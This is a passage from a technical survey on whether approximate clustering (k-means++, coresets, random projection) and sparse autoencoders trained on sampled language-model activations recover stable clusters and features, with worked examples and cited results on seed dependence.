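Reddy's worst case consists of one large, even cluster and k − 1 isolated points, all very far from each other and from the cluster. The algorithm should give each isolated point its own centre, but it occasionally picks a second point from the large cluster and leaves an isolated point without a centre. If missing a point raises the clustering objective to 10,000 times the optimum, this happens in about 0.24% of runs but accounts for 24 of the average of 26.2 times the optimum. Most runs end at about twice the optimum. Repeating the algorithm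 and keeping the result with the lowest objective protects against the rare failures, since the best of ten runs is at most 52.4 times the optimum with a probability of at least 99.9%.

A factor of 26.2 may be too large to guarantee anything for activations. A single cluster containing every activation, centred on the overall mean, has a squared error equal to the total variance of the data. If the best 100,000 centres leave more than 3.8% of that variance unexplained, 26.2 times their error is more than the single cluster's error. The theorem would then allow a result worse than not clustering at all, although this is very unlikely in practice.

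Adding centres improves the guarantee much more than sharper analysis does. *Tight Bounds for k-Median++ and Improved Bounds for k-Means++* (Kaplan and Naori, 2026) shows that with 10% more centres, the expected cost is at most 5.7 times the optimal cost for the original number of centres. A researcher who wants 100,000 clusters can therefore draw 110,000 centres. The bound is then below the total variance if the best clustering with 100,000 centres leaves less than about 17.5% of the variance unexplained.

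Drawing the centres is itself slow, because each draw depends on the distances to all the earlier centres. Without stored activations, drawing 100,000 centres would take 100,000 passes over the data. Mini-batch software therefore usually draws them from a random subset, and scikit-learn has a setting for the subset's size. The k-means++ bound then applies to the k-means objective on the subset. It extends to the full data only if the subset summarises it well, which is the same question that coresets raise.

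### Projecting to fewer dimensions

Random projection multiplies each activation of length d by a random matrix with m rows, producing a vector of length m. The matrix's entries are typically drawn independently from a normal distribution with variance 1/m. The matrix doesn't depend on the data, so a researcher can fix it in advance and apply it to each activation as it arrives.

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma concerns the distances between the projected vectors. For any n points, if m is of order log(n)/ε², then with high probability every pair x, y satisfies

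(1 − ε) · ‖x − y‖ ≤ ‖Πx − Πy‖ ≤ (1 + ε) · ‖x − y‖

where Π is the random matrix and ‖·‖ is ordinary length. The logarithm comes from the number of pairs. A projection to order log(1/δ)/ε² dimensions distorts any one distance by more than ε with probability at most δ. Since n points have about n²/2 pairs, making δ somewhat smaller than 1/n² covers all of them, and log(n²) is only 2 log n. The error is relative to the distance between the two vectors, so the lemma gives no such control over dot products close to zero, including many influence scores.

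Preserving distances also preserves the k-means cost, because the cost of a cluster C depends only on the distances between its members:

cost(C) = (sum of ‖x − y‖² over all ordered pairs x, y in C) / (2 · |C|)

For a billion activations and ε = 0.1, log(n)/ε² is about 2,070 dimensions. *Performance of Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transform for k-Means and k-Medians Clustering* (Makarychev, Makarychev and Razenshteyn, 2018) proved that clustering needs fewer dimensions, on the order of log(k/ε)/ε², to keep the objective for every partition into k clusters within a factor of 1 + ε, however many points there are.

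For 100,000 clusters and ε = 0.1, the formula gives ln(1,000,000)/0.01, or about 1,380 dimensions. That is a twelfth of a model width of 16,384, and it would shrink a billion activations from 33 terabytes to 2.8. But the theorem leaves out a constant factor, and a constant above 12 would cancel the saving. The general version, for distances raised to a power p, includes a factor of p⁴, which is already 16 for k-means, where p = 2. Lowering ε to 0.03 would also cancel the saving, because the formula then gives about 16,700 dimensions, more than the model started with.

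The formula is close to the best possible. Makarychev and colleagues considered a data set of k + 1 points, where each partition into k clusters puts two points together and every other point in its own cluster. The cost of the partition depends only on the distance between those two points, so preserving the cost of every partition means preserving every distance. Any method, random or not, needs on the order of log(k)/ε² dimensions to do that.

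The guarantee covers partitions, not arbitrary sets of centres. *Dimension Reduction for Clustering* (Jiang, Krauthgamer and colleagues, 2025) showed that no matrix that reduces the dimension can preserve the clustering objective for every set of centres. Such a matrix sends some directions to zero, so moving a centre any distance along one of them leaves the projected objective unchanged. After clustering the projected vectors, a researcher should therefore keep the grouping and recompute each centre as the mean of the original activations. If the grouping's objective is within 26.2 times the optimum in the projected space, then at ε = 0.1 it is within about 32 times the optimum in the original space.

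Some researchers may prefer centres that are actual activations, because each then comes with a piece of text to read. Jiang and colleagues note that projecting some data sets then requires order log n dimensions, even for a single cluster. They proved that about (D + log k + log log n)/ε² dimensions are enough for data with doubling dimension D, the measure of simplicity from the theory of coresets. With D = 20 and a billion activations, that is about 3,450 dimensions instead of 1,380, again ignoring constants.

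### What the theorems control

| Method | What the theorem bounds | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Merge-and-reduce and newer streaming algorithms | Cost of every set of k centres | Memory for at least one coreset |
| Mini-batch k-means | Number of iterations before stopping | Batches of order (d/ε)², coordinates between 0 and 1 |
| A single mini-batch step | Distance of each centre from its full-data position | Batches of order k²φ/ε², clusters of equal size |
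| k-means++ | Expected cost relative to the optimum | Distances from all points to the centres so far |
| Random projection, general | Distance between every pair of points | Order log(n)/ε² dimensions |
| Random projection for k-means | Cost of every partition into k clusters | Order log(k/ε)/ε² dimensions |

None of the theorems bounds how many activations an approximate method puts in a different cluster than an exact method would. They also don't cover what the activations in a cluster have in common, which is what a researcher describes when naming the cluster's concept.

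## Does preserving the clustering cost preserve the clusters?

Two clusterings can have nearly the same cost and still group the data in unrelated ways. Suppose 250 activations lie at each corner of a rectangle 1.01 wide and 1 high, and a researcher asks for two clusters. Pairing the corners along the short sides gives a left and a right cluster. Every activation is 0.5 from its centre, so the total cost is 1,000 × 0.5² = 250. Pairing them along the long sides gives a top and a bottom cluster, with a cost of 1,000 × 0.505² ≈ 255.

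The two groupings' costs differ by 2%, but their adjusted Rand index is −0.001, so knowing whether an activation is on the left or the right doesn't help a researcher predict whether it is at the top or the bottom.

A coreset with a 5% error can reverse the order of the two clusterings. An example is four points of weight 250 at the corners of a rectangle with the same middle as the original but its sides swapped, so that it is 1 wide and 1.01 high. Each point is only 0.007 from the activations it represents, so the cost of every pair of centres stays within 3% of its true value. The four points are therefore a valid coreset, but their best clustering separates top from bottom instead of left from right. A researcher who solves the problem perfectly on this coreset gets the wrong clusters, even though the solution is within 2% of the optimum.

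To rule this out, (1 + ε)/(1 − ε) must be below 1.0201, so the error ε must be under about 1%. That takes at least 25 times as many points as a 5% error. A rectangle closer to a square would require an even smaller error, and no fixed error is small enough for every data set.

Schwiegelshohn and Sheikh-Omar (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of k-Means Coresets*, built a much larger example of the same kind. In one version, each of a million points corresponds to a six-digit number. Grouping the points by any one of the six digits gives ten clusters, and all six clusterings have the same cost. Any two of these clusterings agree on only 10% of the points, even when their clusters are matched as well as possible, and this is the lowest agreement possible for ten clusters. Activations could behave this way if, for example, the language, topic and tone of the texts varied independently and contributed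 equally to the spread of the activations.

### When a low cost does determine the clusters

Switching to another clustering algorithm doesn't remove the problem. Ackerman and Moore (2016) proved in *When is Clustering Perturbation Robust?* that no method satisfying two basic requirements can withstand small changes in distances on every data set. The first requirement is that when the method splits three points into two clusters, it groups the closest two. The second is that duplicating every point the same number of times doesn't change the clustering. If the data form three large groups of equal size at almost equal distances, a tiny change in those distances is enough to change which two groups share a cluster. When that happens, 44% of all pairs of points switch between sharing a cluster and being separated. Such methods can therefore be robust only on some data sets, and theorists have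 proposed several conditions under which they are.

Approximation stability is the condition that most directly addresses the problem. *On Euclidean k-Means Clustering with α-Center Proximity* (2018) defines it as the requirement that every clustering costing at most c times the optimum agree with a target clustering on all but a small fraction δ of the points. If the target is the best clustering, a researcher who solves k-means exactly on a coreset with a 10% error needs the condition to hold for c = 1.22. One who relies only on the average-case guarantee for k-means++ starting centres needs it to hold for c = 26.2. The rectangle fails the condition once c reaches 1.0201.

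The condition also makes the clusters easier to find. *Center-based Clustering under Perturbation Stability* (2010) describes a result by Balcan and colleagues for data that satisfies the condition with c = 1 + α. An efficient algorithm can then find a clustering that matches the target on all but an O(δ/α) fraction of points, even if approximating the cost within a factor of 1 + α is computationally hard.

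*Clustering under Perturbation Resilience* (2011) defines data as α-resilient if its best clustering stays the same when each distance is multiplied by its own factor between 1 and α. If a random projection keeps every distance within 10% of its original value, then after rescaling, each distance is between 1 and 1.22 times the original. So if the data is 1.22-resilient, the projected vectors have the same best clustering as the originals.

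However, perturbation resilience only guarantees the stability of the best clustering, which practical algorithms rarely find. Even in resilient data, a group of activations that contributes little to the total cost can be split wrongly without raising that cost much. Approximation stability is the stronger condition. Balcan and Liang showed that if the target is the best clustering, it implies a relaxed form of resilience, in which a small fraction of the points may change cluster.

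Cost stability, which can also reduce the size of a coreset, means that the best clustering with k centres costs much less than the best with k − 1. *The Effectiveness of Lloyd-type Methods for the k-Means Problem* shows that a large enough gap is equivalent to the property a researcher wants, which is that any two low-cost clusterings disagree on only a small fraction of the data. It also warns that without this property, the best clusters might shift drastically in a new sample from the same source.

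The gap has to be large, though. The best single cluster for the rectangle has a cost of 505, about twice that of the best two. Bansal and colleagues' bound for stable data applies to a gap of that size, so such data can need fewer coreset points even when its two best groupings are almost tied. According to *Stability yields a PTAS for k Median and k Means Clustering*, Ostrovsky and colleagues' approximation guarantee assumes that removing one centre raises the cost at least a hundredfold.

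A researcher can sometimes check a particular clustering without knowing the optimum. *The Informativeness of K-Means for Learning Mixture Models* (2017) shows that two clusterings must be similar if both have costs close enough to a certain lower bound. The bound, which Ding and He derived in 2004, is the variance that remains after removing the first k − 1 principal components. For the rectangle it is 250, and both costs must be less than 2% above that. With 100,000 clusters and activations of width 16,384, the principal components account for all the variance, so the bound is zero and the check is useless.

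### Whether activations meet the conditions

A hundredfold gap is implausible for more than a handful of clusters. Suppose that n activations form k clusters of equal size, with an average squared distance of r² to their centres, and that the two nearest centres are a distance D apart. Merging those two clusters adds nD²/(2k) to a total cost of nr². For the total to rise a hundredfold,

nD²/(2k) ≥ 99 · nr², so D ≥ √(198k) · r

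With 20 clusters, the nearest centres have to be 63 times as far apart as a typical activation is from its own centre, and with 100,000 clusters, about 4,450 times as far. Activations scaled to length 1 are never more than 2 apart, so with 100,000 clusters an activation's average squared distance to its own centre would have to be below 0.0000002.

One published measurement indicates how far real data is from this. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, clustered 10,000 prompts in 20 languages. They represented each prompt by the activity of sparse-autoencoder features at the first layer of a model from Google's Gemma 2 family. They reported the silhouette score, which compares a point's average distance to its own cluster (a) with its average distance to the nearest other cluster (b):

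silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A score near 1 means tight clusters that are far apart, and a score near 0 means that points lie about as close to another cluster as to their own. The k-means clusters averaged 0.112. Twenty equal clusters that met the hundredfold condition would score above 0.95. A better solution than the one k-means found might score somewhat higher, and scores might differ for other layers or raw activations, but 0.112 is very far below 0.95.

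Approximation stability could still hold for a small c, such as 1.01, without anything like a hundredfold gap. There seem to be no published direct tests of this on a language model's activations, but a researcher can do a simple partial test by running k-means from several random starting points and comparing the costs and groupings. If two runs have almost equal costs but a low adjusted Rand index, cost doesn't determine the clusters at the quality the algorithm reaches. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence, because they may all have missed the same alternative.

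### Rare groups

A sample can miss a rare pattern altogether. If a pattern occurs on average once in 100 million tokens, a random sample of 100 million tokens misses it with a probability of

(1 − 1/100,000,000)^100,000,000 ≈ 1/e ≈ 37%

A 95% chance of seeing it at least once takes about 300 million tokens, because the expected count is then three and the chance of seeing none is e^(−3), or about 5%. One occurrence is hardly enough to form a cluster, and a 95% chance of at least ten takes about 1.6 billion tokens. Running Llama 3 405B on that many tokens would take about five weeks on the single idealised processor from the earlier estimates.

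These figures assume that a researcher draws tokens independently, but samples usually consist of whole documents, and a rare subject tends to recur within a document. If every document that contains the pattern contains it ten times, such documents turn up only once per billion tokens, and a researcher needs to sample 3 billion tokens for a 95% chance of finding one.

A coreset can lose a pattern that is present in the data. Suppose that a billion activations have length 1, and that the best 100,000 centres leave an average squared distance of 0.4, for a total cost of 400 million. Any two activations are at most 2 apart, so their distances to their nearest centres differ by at most 2. Squaring this bound and averaging over the data set shows that, for any set of 100,000 centres, no activation costs more than 22 times the average. A fraction f of the activations therefore accounts for at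 most 22f of the cost. This means that a coreset with a 5% error can leave out any group of up to about 2.2 million activations, provided that it represents the rest exactly.

Ten activations of a rare pattern are far below that limit. Sensitivity sampling reliably includes them only if its rough initial solution gives them their own centre. If it does, they receive about five of every million draws, and a coreset built from a million draws misses them less than 1% of the time. But k-means++ chooses centres with probability proportional to squared distance, and these ten activations never account for more than one ten-millionth of the total squared distance. Over 100,000 choices, the chance that it picks any of them is at most 1%. If it picks none, they remain inside a larger cluster, and a million draws will probably miss all ten.

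Running k-means on all the data might not find the pattern either. A separate centre for the ten activations lowers the total cost by at most 40. An average cluster in this example has 10,000 activations and a cost of 4,000, so using that centre to split one lowers the total cost more if it reduces the cluster's cost by more than 1%. If a rare group is missing from the result, the approximation may not be the cause, and a larger coreset may not recover the group.

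### Tests on real data

Experiments on coresets usually measure distortion. For a given set of centres, this is the cost on the full data divided by the cost on the coreset, or the inverse if that is larger. A coreset's distortion is the maximum over all sets of centres, and 1 is perfect. No efficient way to find that maximum is known. Schwiegelshohn and Sheikh-Omar proved that the related problem of checking whether a summary is even a weak coreset is co-NP-hard, so an efficient general method for that check almost certainly doesn't exist. They therefore generated five candidate sets of centres with k-means++ and took the highest distortion among them, which may be below the true maximum but never above it.

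Schwiegelshohn and Sheikh-Omar compared five coreset algorithms on datasets of 500,000 to 4.9 million points: census records, forest maps, image features, news articles and the pixels of a photograph. Clusterings found on the coresets had almost the same cost on the full data, whichever algorithm built the coreset, but the coresets' distortions differed strongly. Sensitivity sampling kept distortion close to 1 throughout, while methods that merge nearby points had higher distortion, especially on data with many dimensions.

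A good final clustering is therefore weak evidence that a coreset is accurate. In an extreme case, a summary could contain only the k centres of a good clustering. Running k-means on it returns those centres, which cluster the full data well. But their cost on the summary is zero, so the distortion is infinite, and the summary can't support any other analysis.

*Settling Time vs. Accuracy Tradeoffs for Clustering Big Data* (Draganov, Saulpic and Schwiegelshohn, 2024) tested whether uniform sampling is good enough in practice. It measured distortion only at the centres found on each sample. The table shows the distortion from uniform sampling divided by that from sensitivity sampling, for 100 clusters and samples of 4,000 points.

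| Data set | Points | Dimensions | Uniform ÷ sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census records) | 48,842 | 14 | 1.00 |
| Cover Type (forest maps) | 581,012 | 54 | 1.02 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 60,000 | 784 | 1.03 |
| Census | 2,458,285 | 68 | 1.09 |
| Song | 515,345 | 90 | 1.11 |
| Star (pixels of one image) | 138,500 | 3 | 8.46 |
| Taxi (pick-up locations in Porto) | 754,539 | 2 | 614 |

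Uniform sampling was almost as good on five of the seven data sets but failed badly on the other two, the taxi data and the star image. The taxi data has many clusters of very different sizes. The star image is almost entirely black, with a small group of white pixels that a uniform sample easily under-represents.

The final clusterings didn't always reflect these failures. In a separate test with 50 clusters and samples of 20,000 points, the cost on the taxi data was about 11 times higher with uniform sampling than with the paper's faster version of sensitivity sampling. On the star image, the cost was about 10% lower with uniform sampling.

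Faster forms of importance sampling can also miss clusters. The "lightweight" method favours points far from the mean of the whole data set, so it doesn't need a rough clustering first. In one example with 100,000 points, its 200-point coreset missed a cluster of about 400 points near the overall mean, while sensitivity sampling with a full rough clustering found every cluster. Draganov and colleagues also varied how unequal the cluster sizes were in artificial data. With equal clusters, the lightweight method and their version of sensitivity sampling both had a distortion of 1.03. With the most unequal clusters, the distortion was 2.17 for the lightweight method and 1.12 for theirs.

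The same experiments are somewhat reassuring about merge-and-reduce, whose errors can compound in theory. On six real and artificial data sets, the version of sensitivity sampling tested had distortions of 1.12 to 1.18 with merging and 1.08 to 1.24 without it.

Draganov and colleagues recommend uniform sampling for users who can accept an occasional failure. Checking beforehand whether the clusters are balanced takes as much computation as building a proper coreset, so they advise cautious users to build one. Interpretability researchers have reason to be cautious, because some words and subjects are much more common than others, and clusters of activations are probably just as uneven. The tests used at most 784 dimensions and 500 clusters, though, far fewer than a large study of activations might use. They also measured clustering cost, so even a distortion of 1.02 doesn't show whether the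 points ended up in the same clusters.

### Clusters in interpretability research

Recent interpretability papers use k-means on a much smaller scale than the theory is designed for. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues, 2026) applies k-means to the last-token activations of two contrasting sets of prompts, to divide each concept into subgroups. The cluster centres then determine how to shift the model's activations to steer its behaviour. The experiments cover models with 3 to 32 billion parameters.

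This use depends more on where the centres are than on exact cluster membership. The method blends the shifts for several clusters, with weights that vary smoothly with distance, so an activation near a boundary doesn't abruptly get a different shift. But a completely different clustering would still move the centres. In the rectangle, each centre of the left–right solution is 0.71 from the nearest centre of the top–bottom solution, farther than any activation is from its own centre.

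Marin-Llobet and Ferrando used k-means as a baseline for recovering the language of each prompt, but they report only one score per method, with no spread over random seeds. There also seem to be no published comparisons of mini-batch and full k-means on a language model's activations. Full k-means on 10,000 prompts needs little compute, so researchers could easily repeat it many times and measure how much the clusters vary at this scale.

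In their benchmark, k-means reached an adjusted Rand index of only 0.118 against the true languages. Approximation is unlikely to explain the low score, because k-means can process a data set this small in full. A method that links each prompt to its nearest neighbours and then looks for densely connected groups scored 0.315, even though its clusters were less compact (a silhouette score of 0.005, compared with 0.112 for k-means). This suggests that compactness is the wrong criterion for this task. A larger coreset or more iterations would only bring k-means closer to optimal compactness.

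The amount of data may matter too. When Marin-Llobet and Ferrando repeated the neighbour method with 200 prompts per language instead of 500, and 17 languages instead of 20, the index fell to 0.024 at their default settings. They attribute the drop to the smaller data set. Part of the drop comes from the number of clusters, since the method produced 271 clusters for 17 languages. Even if every cluster had contained a single language, splitting each language into 16 equal clusters would have limited the index to about 0.10.

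To separate the two kinds of failure, a researcher has to compare the approximate clusters with the exact ones, and the exact ones with the labels. Comparing the approximate clusters only with the labels can mislead in either direction. Suppose the activations at the top of the rectangle come from French texts and those at the bottom from German texts. Exact k-means separates left from right and scores about 0 against the language labels. The four-point coreset leads to the wrong optimum, which separates top from bottom and scores 1.

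## Do dictionaries learned from samples of activations find the same features?

Clustering puts each activation in a single group, while a sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes it as a sum of several features from a learned dictionary. The SAE's description suits a model that represents many concepts at once. But very different dictionaries can reconstruct the activations with similarly low error, just as different clusterings can fit them about equally well. Two SAEs trained on the same activations can share fewer than a third of their features.

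### How an SAE learns its dictionary

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation h into a list of feature strengths z, and a decoder, which uses those strengths to rebuild the activation:

z = σ(W_enc · h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec · z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and the matching row of W_enc detects that feature. The function σ sets most strengths to zero and keeps the others positive. Training adjusts both matrices and the offsets b to reduce

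loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · (penalty for using many features)

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activation. In a ReLU SAE, the oldest type, σ replaces negative numbers with zero and the penalty is the sum of the strengths. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest strengths for each activation, so it doesn't need the penalty. BatchTopK applies the same limit to a whole mini-batch, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature.

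Ideally, a researcher would find the dictionary with the lowest loss over everything the model could process. In practice, every step of training approximates this. The table uses the settings from *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026).

| Training step | What it replaces |
|---|---|
| Run the model on a billion tokens of web text | All the text the model might process |
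| Hold 262,144 activations in a buffer and draw 8,192 at random for each update | Random draws from the whole sample |
| Adjust the weights using the gradient for that mini-batch | The gradient for all activations |
| Stop after about 122,000 updates | A search for the lowest possible loss |
| Fix the dictionary at 16,384 features | The number of concepts in the model, which nobody knows |
| Compute the strengths with a single encoder layer | The best sparse combination for each activation |

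Dictionary training starts from random weights, and its loss has many local minima, so the learned dictionary would depend on the random seed even if it were trained on every activation. Unlike activation patching, dictionary learning therefore has no single exact result to compare an approximation with.

### The same data with a different seed

To measure how much the seed matters, Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the starting weights. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions, each time choosing the pairing with the highest total cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones). They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner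 and both similarities were at least 0.7.

Two dictionaries of 131,000 features each, learned from one layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30% of their features, a Jaccard index of about 0.18. Features matched if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, which isn't especially strict because it allows an angle of up to 46 degrees.

Dictionaries trained on Pythia 160M, a much smaller model, overlapped somewhat more, sharing 42% of 32,768 features. Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary still had no match in any of the other eight. Overlap fell when the dictionary was larger or used more features per activation, and it rose with longer training.

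Gerasimov and colleagues looked at individual features instead of pairs of dictionaries. They define a feature's stability as the probability that an independently trained SAE contains a feature whose decoder direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. To estimate this, they trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how many of the other 95 contained a match. They call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. They also compared several types of SAE:

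| SAE type | Active features per activation | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

ReLU dictionaries are far more reproducible but reconstruct the activations less accurately. Paulo and Belrose also found ReLU more stable than TopK. Song and colleagues (2025) found TopK more stable in their settings, possibly because studies differ in how many features never activate.

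In the main GPT-2 experiment, the average feature reappeared in about 75% of runs, compared with 42% for Pythia. One-to-one pairing doesn't explain the gap, because Gerasimov and colleagues tried it and got almost the same matches. However, they used a different model and a dictionary half the size, and they didn't require the encoder directions to agree.

### Different features in the same subspace

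A feature that doesn't reappear may still describe something real. Take four perpendicular directions of length 1, and a second set made by adding and subtracting them:

(½, ½, ½, ½), (½, −½, ½, −½), (½, ½, −½, −½), (½, −½, −½, ½)

Both sets span the same four-dimensional space, so any vector in that space can be written as a combination of the directions in either set. But no direction in one set has a cosine above 0.5 with any direction in the other, so the sets have no features in common under the 0.7 rule. The preference for few active features should pick out one set, but it can fail when many features share a few dimensions.

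Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial activations from 80 features that pointed in general directions and 20 that all lay in one plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but the features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time.

The unstable features in GPT-2 show a similar pattern. They occupy effective dimensions equal to 59–65% of the model's width, compared with about 80% for the stable features. The main directions of the space they span in one run describe the unstable features of other runs almost as well as those runs' own directions do. This is evidence that the runs divide up the same region differently. However, the region is large. A random subspace with 60% of the dimensions would capture 60% of a vector's squared length on average, so knowing that a feature lies in this region reveals little about what it represents.

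Unstable features also affect the model less. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of stable features and, separately, sets of unstable features four times as large, to compensate for the unstable features' lower activity. Removing the stable features damaged the rebuilt activations and the model's predictions much more. An analysis of the main influences on an output is therefore more reliable than an inventory of the whole dictionary.

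### Proposed cures

In the GPT-2 experiments, longer training reduced the unstable share at first, but the share then levelled off and was still near 8% after 10 billion tokens.

Aligned training removes some of the freedom that lets runs diverge. A standard SAE learns a feature's encoder row and decoder column separately, and Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, found that many of these pairs are nearly perpendicular. They fix the inner product of each pair at 1. The value comes from a simple case. If an SAE with one feature and no offsets rebuilds an activation x perfectly, then x = (w_enc · x) w_dec. So x is a multiple of w_dec, and substituting that multiple for x gives w_enc · w_dec = 1. To enforce this for every feature, the method trains a free vector a and computes

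w_enc = a + [(1 − a · w_dec) / ‖w_dec‖²] · w_dec

On Gemma 2 2B, TopK dictionaries trained this way from different seeds stayed more similar to each other throughout training than standard ones did. The method also reconstructed activations better in most tests and nearly eliminated dead features (those that never activate), which made up about 20% of small ReLU dictionaries. But Brzozowski and Chung tested only two models, of 160 million and 2 billion parameters. Their stability score also averages similarity, so it doesn't show how many features would pass the 0.7 test.

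Fel and colleagues proposed archetypal SAEs in 2025. These tie the features to the data by requiring each one to be a weighted average of centres found by running k-means on the activations. A relaxed version lets each feature move a limited distance from that average. Fel and colleagues reported much more stable dictionaries.

In *Ablating Archetypes* (2026), Brzozowski and Chung attributed this stability to the starting point. Every run starts its features at the same k-means centres, so the dictionaries are identical before training begins. They may agree at the end only because training changed them little. Brzozowski and Chung tested this by starting a standard TopK SAE from the same centres. The table shows their results for Pythia 160M, where distance is 1 minus the average cosine similarity of paired features.

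| SAE | Distance between two runs | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, random start | 0.200 | 93.7% |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.170 | 75.8% |
| Standard, shared start | 0.112 | 91.4% |

The shared start made the standard SAE more stable than the archetypal one, with much less damage to reconstruction. When Brzozowski and Chung gave archetypal runs different random starts, the dictionaries moved closer together, but more slowly than standard ones. After 50 million tokens, the archetypal dictionaries were about 0.35 apart and the standard ones about 0.17. The experiments cover only one layer of a small language model and one class of images, with no search over settings, so the archetypal constraint might still help elsewhere.

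The paper also found that cosine similarity can exaggerate agreement when activations lie far from the origin, because centres then point in similar directions whatever they represent. Subtracting the average activation reduced the mean similarity between centres from 0.36 to almost zero.

Using the same seed for different SAEs can affect other comparisons too. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that it had used one seed for every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an earlier study's success in matching features between neighbouring layers probably depended on the shared seed.

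Gerasimov and colleagues instead propose pooling features from several SAEs. They merge near-duplicates, keep the 16,384 features that reappear most often, and briefly train the resulting dictionary. It contained far fewer unstable features than a standard dictionary and explained almost as much variance. It scored slightly better on two benchmark tasks and slightly worse on two others. The method requires training several SAEs instead of one. The brief final training also made some features less stable again, which suggests that the less reproducible directions help to rebuild activations.

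### The same model with different data

Seed experiments hold the data fixed, so they can't show how sampling affects the learned features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on different-sized random samples of activations from one layer of Gemma 2 2B and compared them with a reference SAE trained on 500 million activations. In the table, "same partner" means that the encoder and decoder pairings agree, and "shared" also requires similarities above 0.7.

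| Activations | ReLU, same partner | ReLU, shared | BatchTopK, same partner | BatchTopK, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 76% | 28% | 67% | 2% |
| 25 million | 83% | 41% | 80% | 17% |
| 50 million | 85% | 47% | 83% | 29% |

Reconstruction needs far less data. Ghosh and colleagues replaced the model's activations with the output of one ReLU SAE. The model kept 99.3% of its predictive performance when the SAE was trained on 5 million activations and 99.5% when it was trained on 500 million. But that SAE uses about 1,300 of its 16,384 features at a time, so it isn't very sparse, which makes reconstruction easier than with most SAEs.

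The runs probably started from the same random weights. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the matching features have the same position in both dictionaries, which would be extremely unlikely if the runs had started from different weights. If they did start from the same weights, the low overlap is separate from any effect of changing the seed. A common start could explain why so many features have the same partner without resembling it. In one such pair, the feature from the small sample responds to the word "average" in statistical text, while its partner responds to mathematical formatting.

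The experiment may not fully separate the effect of less data from the effect of less training. Ghosh and colleagues state that every run has the same number of updates and that each activation is used once. With mini-batches of 2,048, one pass over 500 million activations gives about 244,000 updates, while one pass over 5 million gives about 2,400, so the two statements can't both be true. There is no reason to expect 100% overlap even with unlimited data, since two full runs with different seeds might share much less.

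Ghosh and colleagues also proved when a random sample is harmless. As the amount of data grows, an SAE trained on any fixed fraction of it converges to the same features as one trained on all of it, under four conditions:

- Both runs minimise the same objective.
- The loss on each sample approaches the loss on the whole population.
- Training finds the minimum.
- Every minimum has the same features, apart from their order.

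The seed experiments show that at least one of the last two conditions fails at current scales. If both held, two runs on the same large data set would agree.

Which activations are sampled matters, as well as how many. Ghosh and colleagues built samples by repeatedly picking the activation farthest from those already chosen. At 5 million activations, this method favoured unusual activations, which were on average 29% longer than those in the full data. The resulting SAEs reconstructed activations less accurately than SAEs trained on random samples, but their features were easier to describe in 79% of comparisons. Training on a more varied sample therefore produces a different dictionary, not just the same one more efficiently.

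The source of the text also matters. Cho and colleagues, in *FaithfulSAE* (2025), found that SAEs trained on text the model itself had generated agreed better between seeds than SAEs trained on outside text. The interpretability company Goodfire tried several data sets for a Llama 3 8B dictionary and reported in *understanding and steering llama 3* that a collection of chat conversations gave the most effective features for chat applications.

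### Rare features

Paulo and Belrose found that the features that activate least often are the least likely to reappear with a new seed, although some frequently active features were also unique to one run. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. But 0.18% of a billion tokens is still 1.8 million examples, so a shortage of data can't explain why features like these are unstable.

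A sample may miss very rare concepts entirely, and the training procedure can also make them harder to learn. Gerasimov and colleagues treat a feature as dead if it stays inactive for more than 20 mini-batches in a row, or about 164,000 tokens. An extra term in the loss then trains it to reduce whatever error the active features leave. A feature that responds to a concept occurring once in a million tokens will count as dead about 85% of the time, so the extra term may shift it towards something more common. A larger sample alone wouldn't fix this, because the concept would be just as rare within it.

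### When a feature seems to be missing

Some researchers hoped that SAEs would eventually list every feature in a model, which could support safety claims, such as a claim that the model will never lie. Seed dependence undermines such claims most. In one of Paulo and Belrose's Pythia dictionaries, a feature responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its closest match in the other dictionary responds to fragments of words, often in other languages. A researcher with only the second dictionary might conclude that the model has no feature for these citations.

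Training more dictionaries reduces the risk of missing a feature, but slowly for unstable features. If a feature appears in a fraction p of dictionaries, the chance that n independent ones all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.75, two dictionaries miss it about 6% of the time. With p = 0.05, ten dictionaries miss it 60% of the time, and it takes 59 to bring the risk below 5%. Dictionaries trained on the same text can also all miss a concept that the text doesn't contain.

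A more direct test is to train a classifier on the raw activations from texts with and without the concept. If the classifier succeeds on new texts, the activations contain the information, even if the dictionary has no feature for it. Positive findings from an SAE are safer than negative ones. If removing a feature changes the output in the expected way, that result holds even if no other dictionary contains the feature.

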